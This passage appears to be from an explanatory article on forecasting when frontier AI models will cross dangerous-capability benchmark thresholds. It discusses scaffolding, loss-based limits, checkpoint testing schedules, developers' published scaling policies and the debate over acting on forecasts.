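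That was a trend by release date. A forecast from small runs would already have included the effect of any planned increase in compute, so it might have missed by less. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the change could be a measurement artifact and notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small, but doubts that this explains the change.

### What the benchmark level leaves out

The calculation gives the chance that a score will cross 60, not the chance that the model will be dangerous. OpenAI calls its tests proxies and also uses outside experts and human testers. According to its framework, some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them doesn't prove that the model has it.

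The more worrying mistake is to train a model that scores below the level but has the dangerous ability anyway. If there is a 2% chance of this and a 0.6% chance that the model scores above the level, the total risk is about 2.6%. Better forecasting can't reduce the total below 2%, so beyond a certain point the developer gains more by improving the benchmark than by adding small runs.

Users can also improve a model's performance after training, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. If the best scaffold raised a model's log-odds as much as it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on SWE-bench Verified, a score of 31% with a simple scaffold would become 60%. A developer whose threshold is 60% with the best scaffold should therefore compare simple-scaffold forecasts with 31%, and a forecast of 50% would be well over that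 level.

Setting the level by pretraining loss avoids having to choose a scaffold. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses in OpenAI's data despite being almost three years apart. A limit based on loss alone would have treated them as nearly equal.

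Comparing losses between companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models both have a loss of 0.91 per word, but one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.57, although they predict the text equally well. Measuring bits per byte would remove this difference if both companies used the same test text.

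### One forecast or repeated tests

A developer can also test the model during training. Each test replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, so the developer only has to predict how much the score will rise before the next test.

Suppose the level is still 60 and scores rise by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 6 points on that slope. Each test has a standard error of 3 points, about what a benchmark with 280 questions gives. The developer continues only if the chance that the model will be over the level at the next test is below 1%.

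| Compute multiplies before the next test by | Expected rise (points) | Standard error (points) | Highest score at which to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 37 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 46 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 51 |

More frequent tests let the run get closer to the level. This benefit shrinks once noise in the test accounts for most of the error, and adding questions then helps more. The 1% limit applies to each interval separately, so a developer who wants a 1% limit for the whole run needs a stricter one at each test.

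Developers' published rules are less specific than this table. OpenAI's framework, from May 2026, calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

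If training compute grows fivefold a year, an interval of 3 to 6 months corresponds to a 1.5- to 2.2-fold increase in compute. In the example, that would raise scores by about 3.5 to 7 points. But this is growth from one generation of models to the next, and compute accumulates much faster within a single run. A 90-day run could fit entirely between two reports. On constant hardware, it reaches a tenth of its compute on day 9 and half on day 45. The developer would have to test on about days 11, 23, 45 and 90 to cover every doubling.

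A model tested partway through a run usually scores lower than it would if the developer finished its training at that point, because its learning rate is still high and it hasn't gone through reinforcement learning. For a fair test, the developer would have to copy the model, lower the copy's learning rate, give it some post-training and then elicit its best performance. Otherwise, the developer would have to add the expected effect of these steps to the measured score.

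Testing also takes time, even when the model already exists. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company believed Astra had reached that level. If a 90-day run continued during two weeks of testing on its day-45 checkpoint, its compute would grow by about 31%, adding about 2.3 points in the example. The margin must also cover that increase, unless the developer stops the run during the test.

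OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, when the company could not rule it out. If "ruling out" meant a chance below 1%, a developer whose forecast had a standard error of 9.5 points could rule out a crossing only if the forecast was below 38. A developer who applied this standard to forecasts would often have to prepare for a level that the model did not reach.

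A developer can use a forecast to decide whether to start a training run, when there is no model to test yet. The developer can also use it to choose when to run the first test. If the forecast stays far below the performance level in question for the first half of the run, the developer can save most of the tests for the second half.

### Whether forecasts are good enough to act on

The case for acting on forecasts is that their errors are limited and that developers can scale up gradually. In the example, tripling the compute with each new model raises the score by about 9.5 points. The developer has already measured the last model's score, so even a forecast with an error of several points can show that a level is one or two models away, which is enough warning to start work on security.

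Pachocki proposes a policy that depends on this kind of predictability. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The case against relying on forecasts is that their errors are likely to be largest for new abilities, which may be the most dangerous. When small models score at chance, Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method can predict where scores start to rise only about four times further ahead in compute. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's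 remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI can't easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because of the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability.

Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He agrees that governments should be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, but argues that risk assessment is not yet advanced enough to prevent disputes over which models to block. A compute cap doesn't require a forecast for each model, but someone still has to decide how high to set it, and the same amount of compute can become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

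Both sides can accept the same error figures, because high and low forecasts need different precision. If the level is 60 and the standard error is 9.5 points, a forecast of 70 means an 85% chance of crossing it. That justifies preparing or waiting, even if the forecast is somewhat biased. A forecast of 40 means a chance of about 2%, but this covers only the ability the benchmark measures and assumes the trend holds. So the developer would still need to test the model during training, including for abilities nobody forecast.
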